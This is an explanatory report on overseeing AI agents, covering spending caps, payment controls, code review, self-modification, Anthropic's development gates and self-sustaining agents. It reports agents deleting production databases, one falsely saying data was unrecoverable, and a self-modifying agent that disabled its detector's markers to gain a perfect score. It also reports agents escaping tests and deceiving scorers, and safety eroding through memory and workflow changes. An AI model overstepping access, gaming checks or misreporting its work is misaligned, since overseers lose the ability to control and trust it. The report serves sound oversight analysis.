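The most an agent can lose before anyone notices is its cap multiplied by the number of allowance periods that pass and the number of agents with their own cap. At 200 dollars a day, the tea shop's agent can spend 600 dollars in three days. If it starts fifty sub-agents, each with a separate 200-dollar cap, they can spend 50 × 200 × 3, or 30,000 dollars, in the same time. If all fifty share one cap, the limit stays at 600 dollars.

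The last column of the table covers a 72-hour gap between noon checks. The gap spans parts of four calendar days, so it includes four daily allowances.

| Arrangement | Three daily allowances | Noon to noon, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 200 dollars a day | $600 | $800 |
| Fifty sub-agents, 200 dollars a day each | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Fifty sub-agents sharing 200 dollars a day | $600 | $800 |
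| Fifty sub-agents sharing a total budget of 500 dollars | $500 | $500 |

The 50-dollar purchase limit would not reveal the problem, because fifty sub-agents could make 200 purchases a day at exactly 50 dollars each without breaking the rules.

Whether sub-agents share a spending cap depends on which system counts their spending. If they all use one card number, the card company counts their purchases together. If the harness gives each new agent its own allowance, or the agent can create more virtual cards, the total limit grows with the number of agents. The AP2 specification leaves transferring mandates between agents out of scope. An open mandate works only with the signing key it names, so sub-agents without that key would have to buy through the main agent. Giving each of fifty sub-agents its own mandate would normally require fifty approvals from the owner, who might by then be tapping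 "approve" without reading.

Software that enforces a shared cap must also handle simultaneous requests. If all fifty sub-agents each try to spend 50 dollars at once, and the software checks every request before recording any of them, it will find the allowance unused fifty times and approve 2,500 dollars. To prevent this, the software has to set aside the money for each purchase as soon as it approves the request.

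The total budget in the table, unlike a daily allowance, limits the loss even if nobody checks. AP2's budget condition is a total budget. But one faulty sub-agent can use up the money the others need, and the shop may run out of tins while the owner is at work.

### Who wants the final click?

Most consumers in recent surveys don't want an agent to buy things without their approval. ACI Worldwide, a payments company, commissioned a survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain. Sataua reports that only 7 percent would let an AI assistant make purchases without approval under conditions set in advance, and that more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. A Mastercard report found that one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

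Both companies sell payment services that they say will make agents more trustworthy, so they have a reason to emphasise distrust. People may also change their minds with experience, as many programmers have. Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that the popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse had brought shopping by agents to a turning point. As of September, however, Muse still left the final approval to the user. The 138 million payments on Base are mostly tiny purchases of things like data and computation, so they don't contradict the surveys.

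In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 57 percent of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. A second approver may know that the first supplier was chosen for its reliability, but can also become as careless as the first approver. Open mandates are a compromise in which the user approves the conditions once and the agent makes the purchase later. They suit routine purchases, such as a regular order of tins, better than one-off purchases, such as a wedding dress.

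### Payment systems as a point of control

In September 2025, Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, argued on its staff blog that financial infrastructure could help govern AI agents. Governments already watch the supply of advanced computer chips to influence which models companies can train, but this gives them little control over what an existing model does. An agent with access to money is more capable because it can hire people, rent computers or buy advertising. Payments are measurable, and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and other companies that can see and block them.

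Governments already use these companies to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. Denton argues that imperfect enforcement is enough if it makes unwanted activity sufficiently difficult. Regulators could require wallets that agents control to be registered, cap their transactions, flag unusual payments, or prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency. These rules would apply to agents' money, not people's own finances. Regulators could relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated.

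The obvious objection to this argument is that an agent could use a wallet that no intermediary can freeze. Denton replies that most important economic activity still involves the regulated financial system, and that people usually have to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money eventually. Regulators can monitor those conversions. Even decentralised networks tend to develop large intermediaries, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

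The x402 figures weaken the first reply. According to FintecDaily, the largest category of purchases is inference, which means running AI models. An agent with a wallet can therefore already buy some of the computation it needs without converting its money. This matters most if the agent can also earn enough to cover its costs. The amounts are still small, totaling a little over 50 million dollars across all networks.

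The point about intermediaries is stronger. USDC's issuer can freeze the coins at a particular address, so an agent that pays in USDC is still subject to outside control. The agent could switch to ether, which has no issuer, but it would still need sellers who accept ether. Companies that sell computing power have offices and bank accounts, so a government can order them to refuse certain customers. But they would have to recognise those customers, which is difficult if an agent can open a new wallet whenever a seller blocks the old one. Registration would therefore work poorly for anyone trying to hide an agent, though it would work well for the tea shop's owner.

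Another weakness is that freezing a wallet doesn't bring back money that has already left it, whereas a bank can sometimes recover a card payment after a dispute. Both remedies depend on someone noticing the problem first, and thousands of ten-cent payments may never look suspicious enough to flag.

Payment controls are much better suited to limiting what an agent can buy, hire or rent than to stopping it from exploiting software flaws. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through such flaws, and blocking their payments would not have stopped them. Denton therefore goes too far in writing that agents without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale".

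They also give more power to banks and regulators than to the agent's principal. Denton leaves open whether central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority should have that power. A regulator's emergency switch might stop a runaway agent that the tea shop's owner hadn't noticed, but it might also block a legitimate order for tins, and the owner couldn't turn the payments back on.

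## Who controls what an agent deploys and where it runs?

A spending cap doesn't limit the damage an agent can do without spending money. The tea shop's agent can break the checkout page with the same login it needs to fix a spelling mistake.

With the right credentials, an agent can release software to a live system, rent or reassign the computers it runs on, and start sub-agents. Each of these used to require a person's cooperation. A colleague reviewed a programmer's code before release. Whoever held the account with the cloud company decided how many rented computers to run and who could use them. A manager approved each extra worker, and someone gave the worker a login and closed it when they left. An agent can do all three in seconds, and its account settings largely determine whether anyone gets a chance to refuse.

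### One change at the tea shop

Suppose the shop's agent decides to offer free postage on orders over 30 dollars. In a careful software team, the change would go through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Can the owner still refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent edits a copy of the site's code and opens a pull request, which asks to merge the edit into the main version | Yes, by closing the request |
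| Test | Software places sample orders and reports failures | Only through tests written beforehand, which can block the merge |
| Review | Someone other than the author reads the change | Yes, before any customer sees it |
| Release | The hosting service puts the merged code on the live site, perhaps for a few customers first | Yes, if release needs a separate approval; it often follows automatically |
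| Monitoring | Software watches for errors or falling sales | Only by undoing the release, which leaves existing orders in place |

A test can confirm that a 31-dollar order ships free, but it won't show that the shop loses money posting heavy teapots across the country unless somebody thought to test for that. An owner who reads the proposal might spot the problem immediately.

The tea shop skips these stages because its agent edits the live site directly. To restore them, the owner would have to give the agent a separate account that can only propose changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people in five open-source projects. Once a third party had approved them, the two groups' requests were almost equally likely to be merged (95 percent for agents and 96 percent for people). Without that approval, 12 percent of agents' requests were merged, compared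 with 61 percent of people's, mostly because people merged their own. In another project, the same deletion of code was merged under a human's name and stalled under a bot's. An agent that works through its owner's account can therefore also gain the owner's ability to skip review.

### When another agent does the review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of those that received any review, 59 percent were reviewed only by agents. More than a quarter of the comments people made were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check.

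*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45 percent of the pull requests that only agents had reviewed and 68 percent of those that only humans had reviewed. People may save their attention for changes they already want, so this gap doesn't prove that agents are worse reviewers. Better evidence comes from the agents' comments on 98 pull requests that had only agent reviews and were closed without merging. In 60 percent of these, at most 30 percent of the reviewing agent's comments had useful content.

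Like auto mode's reviewer, an agent that reviews code can't know what the owner never wrote down, such as the cost of posting teapots. If it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may misread the request in the same way. A human who reviews a change also learns how it works, which helps when it breaks. Williamson, chief technology officer of the debugging company Undo, warns in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that engineers may never gain that detailed knowledge of code an agent wrote in seconds.

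### How much code goes in unreviewed?

Estimates vary widely, and the highest comes from Duma and colleagues, who used data from 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) followed projects until February 2026 and found that review of agents' changes had improved greatly. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* and *Autonomy* use more recent samples from a tracker of public code.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Agents' changes | People's changes |
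|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | 2025 | No recorded review | 61% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds of author | 2025 | No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | February 2026 | No review | About 12% | About 14% |
| Amplifying | May to June 2026 | Merged with no human reviewer | 44% | – |
| Amplifying | July to August 2026 | Merged with no human reviewer | 55% | – |

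Much of the 61 percent seems to come from the kind of project that uses agents. Within the same projects, people's changes went unreviewed slightly more often than agents' did. A calculation from the study's totals shows that 30 percent of agents' changes and 31 percent of people's had at least one human reviewer. Many small projects never required review, even before they used agents.

Amplifying's higher figures may partly reflect its stricter test, which requires a human reviewer. Its samples are small (230 and 268 changes), and it is still adding agents, so the rise over the summer may not be real. But the products differed greatly in the later sample, where 80 percent of GitHub Copilot's changes had a human reviewer, compared with 32 percent of Codex's.

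A missing record also doesn't mean that nobody looked, since someone working alone may read an agent's code and merge it without comment. But a recorded review can be just a quick look. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged requests by hand and found no visible exchange of feedback or corrections by a reviewer in 79 percent of them.

All these figures describe merges in public projects, and merged code doesn't always go live. The main evidence on companies' live systems is Undo's July and August 2026 survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies. The leaders estimated that 35 percent of AI-generated code goes live before their teams fully understand it. These estimates are rough, and Undo sells tools for understanding code.

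Reviewers also have more to read. Pull requests have nearly doubled in size, as has the amount of AI-authored code, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, which draws on data from more than 400 companies. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani estimates that AI yields about four times as much code but only a tenth more delivered value, and attributes the gap to review work.

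### What breaks afterwards

In Undo's survey, 81 percent of leaders linked at least one outage or other production incident in the previous six months to AI coding tools. The survey has no comparison group, and large companies have incidents without AI too. Harvey, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, says heavier AI use goes with more rollbacks of changes already in production.

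*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. The study looked for pull requests that corrected a merged change within 30 days, and had people and a model check whether each one fixed the original. Over the same months, 3.7 percent of agents' changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. About 70 percent of the fixes to agents' changes were made by the same agent that wrote the original, so the repairs often didn't bring a human back in either.

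The number of changes merged may matter more than this difference in rates. A team that merges 100 human-written changes a month would expect to fix about two of them. If agents let it merge 400, it would expect to fix about 15. The agents in the study date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In the same study, more than 95 percent of agents' changes needed no verified fix within a month, which supports a more optimistic view. Automated tests probably helped by screening out some bad work, or at least alerting people to it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that merged changes by agents had almost no failed automated checks, while rejected changes failed them more often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* suggests that projects also choose sensibly what to review. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, agents' bug fixes were merged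 without review 25 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for their changes to tests.

That second figure is worrying if tests are supposed to replace the reviewer. An agent that misunderstands the postage rule can make the same mistake in the code and in the test, and the code will then pass. The owner could get more from reading the tests than the code, because a short list of sample orders and expected prices is easier to judge.

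Staged release limits the harm from mistakes that pass the tests. If the shop takes ten orders an hour and new code overcharges every customer, a full release would affect 240 orders before the owner's next daily check. Releasing the code to a tenth of customers would affect about 24. But automatic monitoring would then have only one bad order an hour to detect, compared with a thousand at a retailer that takes 10,000 orders an hour. Staged release therefore protects large businesses much better than small ones, unless the shop keeps each change at the first stage until the owner has checked it.

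### Two deleted databases

None of these stages helps when an agent can reach the live system some other way. In July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). Replit is a platform that lets people build software by describing it. The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, and held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

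In *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the customer, SaaStr, describes eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The underlying problem was that testing and the live app shared one database, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent then falsely claimed that the data couldn't be recovered, which nearly stopped SaaStr from getting it back.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and production, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. Replit also added one-click restoration and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything, and gave the agent access to Replit's recovery instructions. Replit's *Development and production* confirms that agent sessions now connect to the development database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but said they still didn't enforce a code freeze.

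Having a separate test system did not protect the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in the test system. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found another key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

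Crane wrote before the data was recovered. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the hosting company, Railway, restored all of it. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands.

Crane says every Railway key had unlimited power, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even the narrowest key could delete storage in the environment it covered. PocketOS could have limited the damage to one project, but it couldn't have made a key that only changed web addresses.

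### Roles broader than the task

Cloud companies usually grant access through roles, which are bundles of permissions. Anthropic reports that when its staff asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer blocked this because the role didn't match the request. An administrator can usually create new accounts and keys, and these might still work after the owner cancels the original key.

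Anthropic describes two more actions that the reviewer blocked. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which would have released confidential material without anyone deciding to publish it. In a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Anthropic chose these examples to promote its reviewer, so they can't show how many similar actions the reviewer missed.

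Companies can bring some decisions about computers back under code review by describing the machines they want in files that software uses to rent them. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests for such files. Those from agents that didn't disclose their involvement had a median of 302 changed lines, against 71 for people's. Projects merged 87 percent of these agents' requests and 79 percent of people's, but within the same projects the agents' rate was 4 percentage points lower, so the higher overall rate doesn't mean that reviewers trusted agents more. The typical agent request gives a reviewer about four times as many lines to check, and a single wrong number in them could change how many machines the company rents. Ten machines at 2 dollars an hour would cost 14,400 dollars over 30 days. Cloud companies often bill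 afterwards, so even if the tea shop's card were declined, the owner would still owe the money.

A review step doesn't protect users if the agent can apply changes without waiting for approval. Abdelwahab says Railway's agent prepares destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect. But a customer's *Incident Report* on Railway's forum describes the agent preparing, applying and deploying changes in one sequence, without pausing for review. The agent reportedly couldn't read the values of some secret settings, treated them as missing, and overwrote them.

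### Sub-agents that stay behind

*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes manager agents that start when triggered, delegate work to helper agents, check the results and consult a human only on decisions a human must make. Some people may already run hundreds or thousands of agents this way. At this level of autonomy, an engineer relies mostly on evidence the agents supply, such as passing tests and screenshots, and steps in when something fails.

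No one has to approve each new sub-agent, and the simplest way to give one access is to share the main agent's credentials. Suppose the shop's agent starts a sub-agent to check rivals' prices every night and gives it its login for the shop's website. The sub-agent only needs to read other companies' pages, but it can also edit the shop's. The website's records will show the same login for both agents, so the owner can't easily tell which one changed a price.

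If the helper runs as a scheduled job on a rented computer, closing the main agent doesn't necessarily stop it. The owner might replace the main agent in June and find prices still changing in July. Cancelling the shared login would stop the price changes, but it would also stop the shop's stock system if that uses the same login.

A separate, short-lived key for each sub-agent would avoid most of this. Railway's newer connection for agents already issues short-lived keys, and the user chooses which projects they cover. A price checker whose key expires each morning would need a new one every night. If only the owner's software can issue that key, the owner can end the job by not renewing the key, even without knowing which computer the job runs on.

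## What can people still approve when an agent changes itself?

A key that expires each morning lets the owner decide every day whether a sub-agent may keep working. The owner usually bases that decision on the agent's past behavior, but an agent that can edit itself may behave differently today. Suppose the tea shop's agent adds "offer a refund before the customer complains" to its own instructions. The owner approved the agent before that change, and so has little basis for predicting what it will do with refunds.

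### From notes to successors

An agent modifies itself when it changes its own instructions, tools, code or model. In the most ambitious form of self-modification, the agent helps build the model that will replace it.

| What changes | Where it happens today | Who normally has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions and procedures | Ordinary products, including many agents with memory | Often nobody, unless the owner makes the file read-only |
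| Tools and harness code | Coding agents that write their own tools, and research systems that rewrite most of their harness | An automatic test in research systems, or a code reviewer in a careful company |
| The agent's own model, through fine-tuning | Mostly research on openly available models | The researchers who start the training and decide whether to use the result |
| The next model | AI companies, with staff directing the work | The company's staff and executives |

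Changes lower in the table are harder to inspect. The tea shop's owner can read a new instruction in seconds, while reviewing new harness code takes a programmer and some time. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the numbers inside a model, and even a small model has billions of them. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers whether the agent still follows a spending rule, so people have to judge the new model mainly by testing it.

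An AI system that designs and trains its own successor without people would achieve full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that AI has not reached this point and might never reach it, but could do so sooner than most institutions are ready for.

### An approval covers one version

People approve an agent based on evidence about the version they examined, such as a test, a trial week or a look at its instructions. Each later change makes that evidence a little less relevant, even if the change looks harmless.

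Suppose each change has a 1 percent chance of breaking a safeguard unnoticed, such as a rule that sends refunds above 30 dollars to the owner. If the chances are independent, the probability that the safeguard survives 100 changes is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. An agent that makes five changes a day makes 100 in 20 days. By then the safeguard is probably broken, even if the owner approved every change and was right that each was 99 percent safe.

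Retesting improves these odds. The table is based on the assumptions that the test always passes a working safeguard, that the owner undoes any change that fails the test, and that the test always misses a fault it has missed once.

| Testing arrangement | Chance that the safeguard works after 100 changes |
|---|---|
| No retest | 37% |
| One test at the end, which catches 90% of broken safeguards, and the agent passes | 85% |
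| A test after every change, which catches 90% of faults | 90% |
| A test after every change, which catches 99% of faults | 99% |

Of 1,000 such agents, about 366 still have a working safeguard, and all of them pass. About 63 of the other 634 also pass, so the safeguard works in 366 of the 429 that pass, or about 85 percent. Testing after every change gives only slightly better odds at the end, but it also keeps a detectable fault from operating for weeks.

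Repeating a test helps only if it misses problems at random. If the test doesn't include splitting one large refund into two small ones, repeating it won't reveal that loophole. The owner would gain more from a new kind of test.

The 1 percent figure may also be too optimistic for an agent that keeps whichever changes raise its score. Asking the owner about large refunds takes hours, so a version that stops asking will look faster. The agent is then more likely to keep the version with the broken safeguard, so faults become more common among the changes it keeps than among those it tries.

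### An agent that rewrote its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In practice, most changes can't be proved beneficial, so the 2025 system tests each one instead.

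It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the software picks a version from an archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. That version reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent, as some ancestors of the best final version did.

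After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent solved 50 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The model itself stayed the same, and the gains came from better editing tools and from procedures such as making several attempts and choosing the best. These scores are now dated, since models have come close to the maximum on SWE-bench.

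Nobody approved the individual changes. People had chosen the benchmarks, confined the agents to a sandbox, set time limits and written the outer loop, which picks parent agents and maintains the archive. The agents couldn't edit that loop.

Later systems have loosened some of these arrangements. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem, so the version that finishes a job may differ from the one that started it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from 2026, guides its search by measuring how productive all of an agent's descendants are. A reviewer using the same standard would have to judge a version partly by what it might turn into. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Approving that procedure at the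 start would cover only its first version.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used their system to try to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool request and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. It once reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect when the model was imitating tool use, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it used a real tool, then checked for those markers in the model's own text. After 150 rounds, one version had scored 1.67 out of a possible 2.0 by actually reducing the imitation. Another, number 114, scored 2.0 after only two changes, but it had stopped recording the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector could no longer catch the model if it invented results.

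Anyone choosing by score would have picked version 114. A hurried reviewer who read the change might also have missed the problem, because a comment in the new code described it as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine cleanup.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code, and they found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code. But the hidden code still relied on records that the agent produced. An independent test therefore needs its own source of evidence. At the tea shop, a test of the refund rule should use the payment company's records instead of the agent's log.

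### Safety lost along the way

Interfering with its safeguard raised Version 114's score, but safeguards can also weaken when nothing rewards the agent for weakening them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution" and tested for it in four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

Safety fell in every system examined whose model trained on practice problems it had set itself. In two of the models, measured every ten steps over a 200-step training run, the decline was gradual, even though the practice problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. After training itself, a separate agent that operates a computer carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

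Memory can have a similar effect without any training. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large openly available model, summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful code, with those lessons in its context window. For the workflow test, another system spent 20 rounds optimising how an agent answers programming questions and produced a workflow that makes three independent attempts and combines them.

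| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result is especially awkward for anyone who approves changes by reading them. The step that combined the three attempts favored the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the one that worked. Making three attempts looks like sensible engineering, so a reviewer would probably have found nothing to object to without running the new workflow on harmful requests.

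In another memory test, similar to the tea shop's situation, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds while researchers checked its conduct every ten. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An owner who checked only at rounds 50 and 100 would have missed the change for 40 rounds. In a medical case from the same study, after reassurance had worked well earlier, an agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing.

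In the tool tests, agents worked through 25 pairs of jobs. An agent might build a tool to unpack an archive in the first job, then reuse it in the second on a file that could be malicious. On average, 65.5 percent of runs were unsafe, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used it carelessly. Agents also seldom noticed malicious code hidden in public software they were about to adopt. The best model refused 7 percent of this software, rising to 69 percent when it was explicitly told to assess the software's safety first.

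The tool figures show that agents build and choose tools badly, but not that self-modification made them worse, because there was no earlier version to compare them with. Many of the remembered experiences in the memory tests were written by hand to tempt the agent. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. The before-and-after results are stronger evidence, because the same model became less safe after changes intended only to improve its work. More safety training on one self-trained model raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its rate before self-training.

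### What an independent test costs

An agent that controls the tests can improve its score by making them easier, and the owner then can't use a pass to judge any of its other changes. Some of OpenAI's agents were already looking for ways to deceive a scorer in July 2026. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part it cannot edit, which can evaluate and halt the rest. That part would have to include the test cases, the evidence they use and the rule for passing.

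Testing this way takes money and attention. To be 95 percent confident that an agent breaks a rule less than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs 299 runs with no violations. At ten cents a run, testing one version of the tea shop's agent costs about 30 dollars, and testing 100 versions costs about 3,000 dollars. If the owner spent 15 seconds checking each run by hand, one version would take 75 minutes, nearly four days' worth of the owner's attention. Testing ten changes together takes a tenth as many runs as testing them separately, but the tester can't tell from a failure which change caused it.

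Zhang, Hu and colleagues faced the same problem with ordinary performance tests. Testing all 80 new versions on 200 SWE-bench problems each would have taken 16,000 attempts, so they gave each version ten problems first, another 50 if it could still edit code, and the remaining 140 only if it ranked near the top. Even so, one run took about two weeks. An owner could save money by letting the agent try many changes in a sandbox and fully testing only the version about to deal with customers.

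Tests also become less reliable when people use them to choose between versions. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 problems that guided its selection but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14 percent on both. Picking the highest score from many versions partly rewards luck on those particular problems. People therefore have to reserve fresh test cases that play no part in the agent's development, and replace them once they have influenced a decision.

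### How much of its own development Claude does

The people who build Claude face the same difficulty on a larger scale. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures imply that each engineer now adds over six times as much Claude-written code as they used to add in total. Anthropic cautions that counting lines almost certainly overstates productivity gains. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude let them produce about four times as much.

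Claude also runs experiments. In an April demonstration, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

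Choosing what to work on remains more of a human strength. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time. A model could therefore be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes but still be a poor replacement for the researcher.

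In the June report, human approval comes mostly at the start and end of the work. People set the goals and scoring rules, then review the results. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. This check is useful but incomplete, since Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

The public can't easily check how well these gates work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the relevant part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs that progress is speeding up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to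 Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledging the limits of the company's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Anthropic has also tried to limit how much its models help other people build frontier models. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with measures that made it less effective at handling such requests. Futurism reported that the company quickly adjusted the measures after AI researchers objected.

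### A 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait tests a rule that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants governments to impose on the whole industry. He proposes a longer legal minimum, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the postponement.

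Two groups of forecasters have estimated how much difference waiting would make. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model, so the two sets of estimates share its assumptions.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
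|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, from 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, from 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, from 60 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks causes an even shorter delay, about two or three days. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" to reduce the risks. On these figures, the 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of a year.

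Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is far too weak on its own. He would prefer limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research, and thinks it would be best to pause that research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A wait also gives people at least two weeks to examine a model before it does the research. That could matter, since OpenAI took 12 days after restarting its July tests to notice that agents had broken out again. But a fixed wait ends on a set date even if no one has tested the model well. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency that needed more time would have to extend the wait.

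### Does human review still set the pace?

Anthropic's June report offers some reassurance to people who think such gates are unnecessary. It says human code review has become a bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, and an agent writes it instantly, the review still takes two hours, so the team can work at most five times as fast.

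Outsiders have also questioned how near full self-improvement is. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw sincere belief in Anthropic's account, but also "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing". Anthropic itself says progress could stall because models never acquire a good researcher's judgement, though it thinks this unlikely.

However, a review bottleneck is a weak safeguard because a company has a strong incentive to remove it. The company can hire more reviewers, but it can also shorten the reviews or hand more of them to Claude. Slow review also doesn't guarantee that the reviewers understand the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

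Companies can also revise their promises to keep these gates. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, committed the company to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The third version moves away from that commitment, on the grounds that the overall risk depends on several developers. The 14-day wait is also voluntary, and Anthropic could shorten it as easily as lengthen it unless a law like the one Amodei proposes removed that choice.

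## Could an agent keep running without human support?

A principal who has lost every other means of control over an agent can usually still stop paying for the models, computers and tools it needs. A self-sustaining agent would remove that option by earning enough to cover its own costs. If it could also copy itself to new computers and change its methods whenever something blocked them, it might keep running after its principal lost interest or died.

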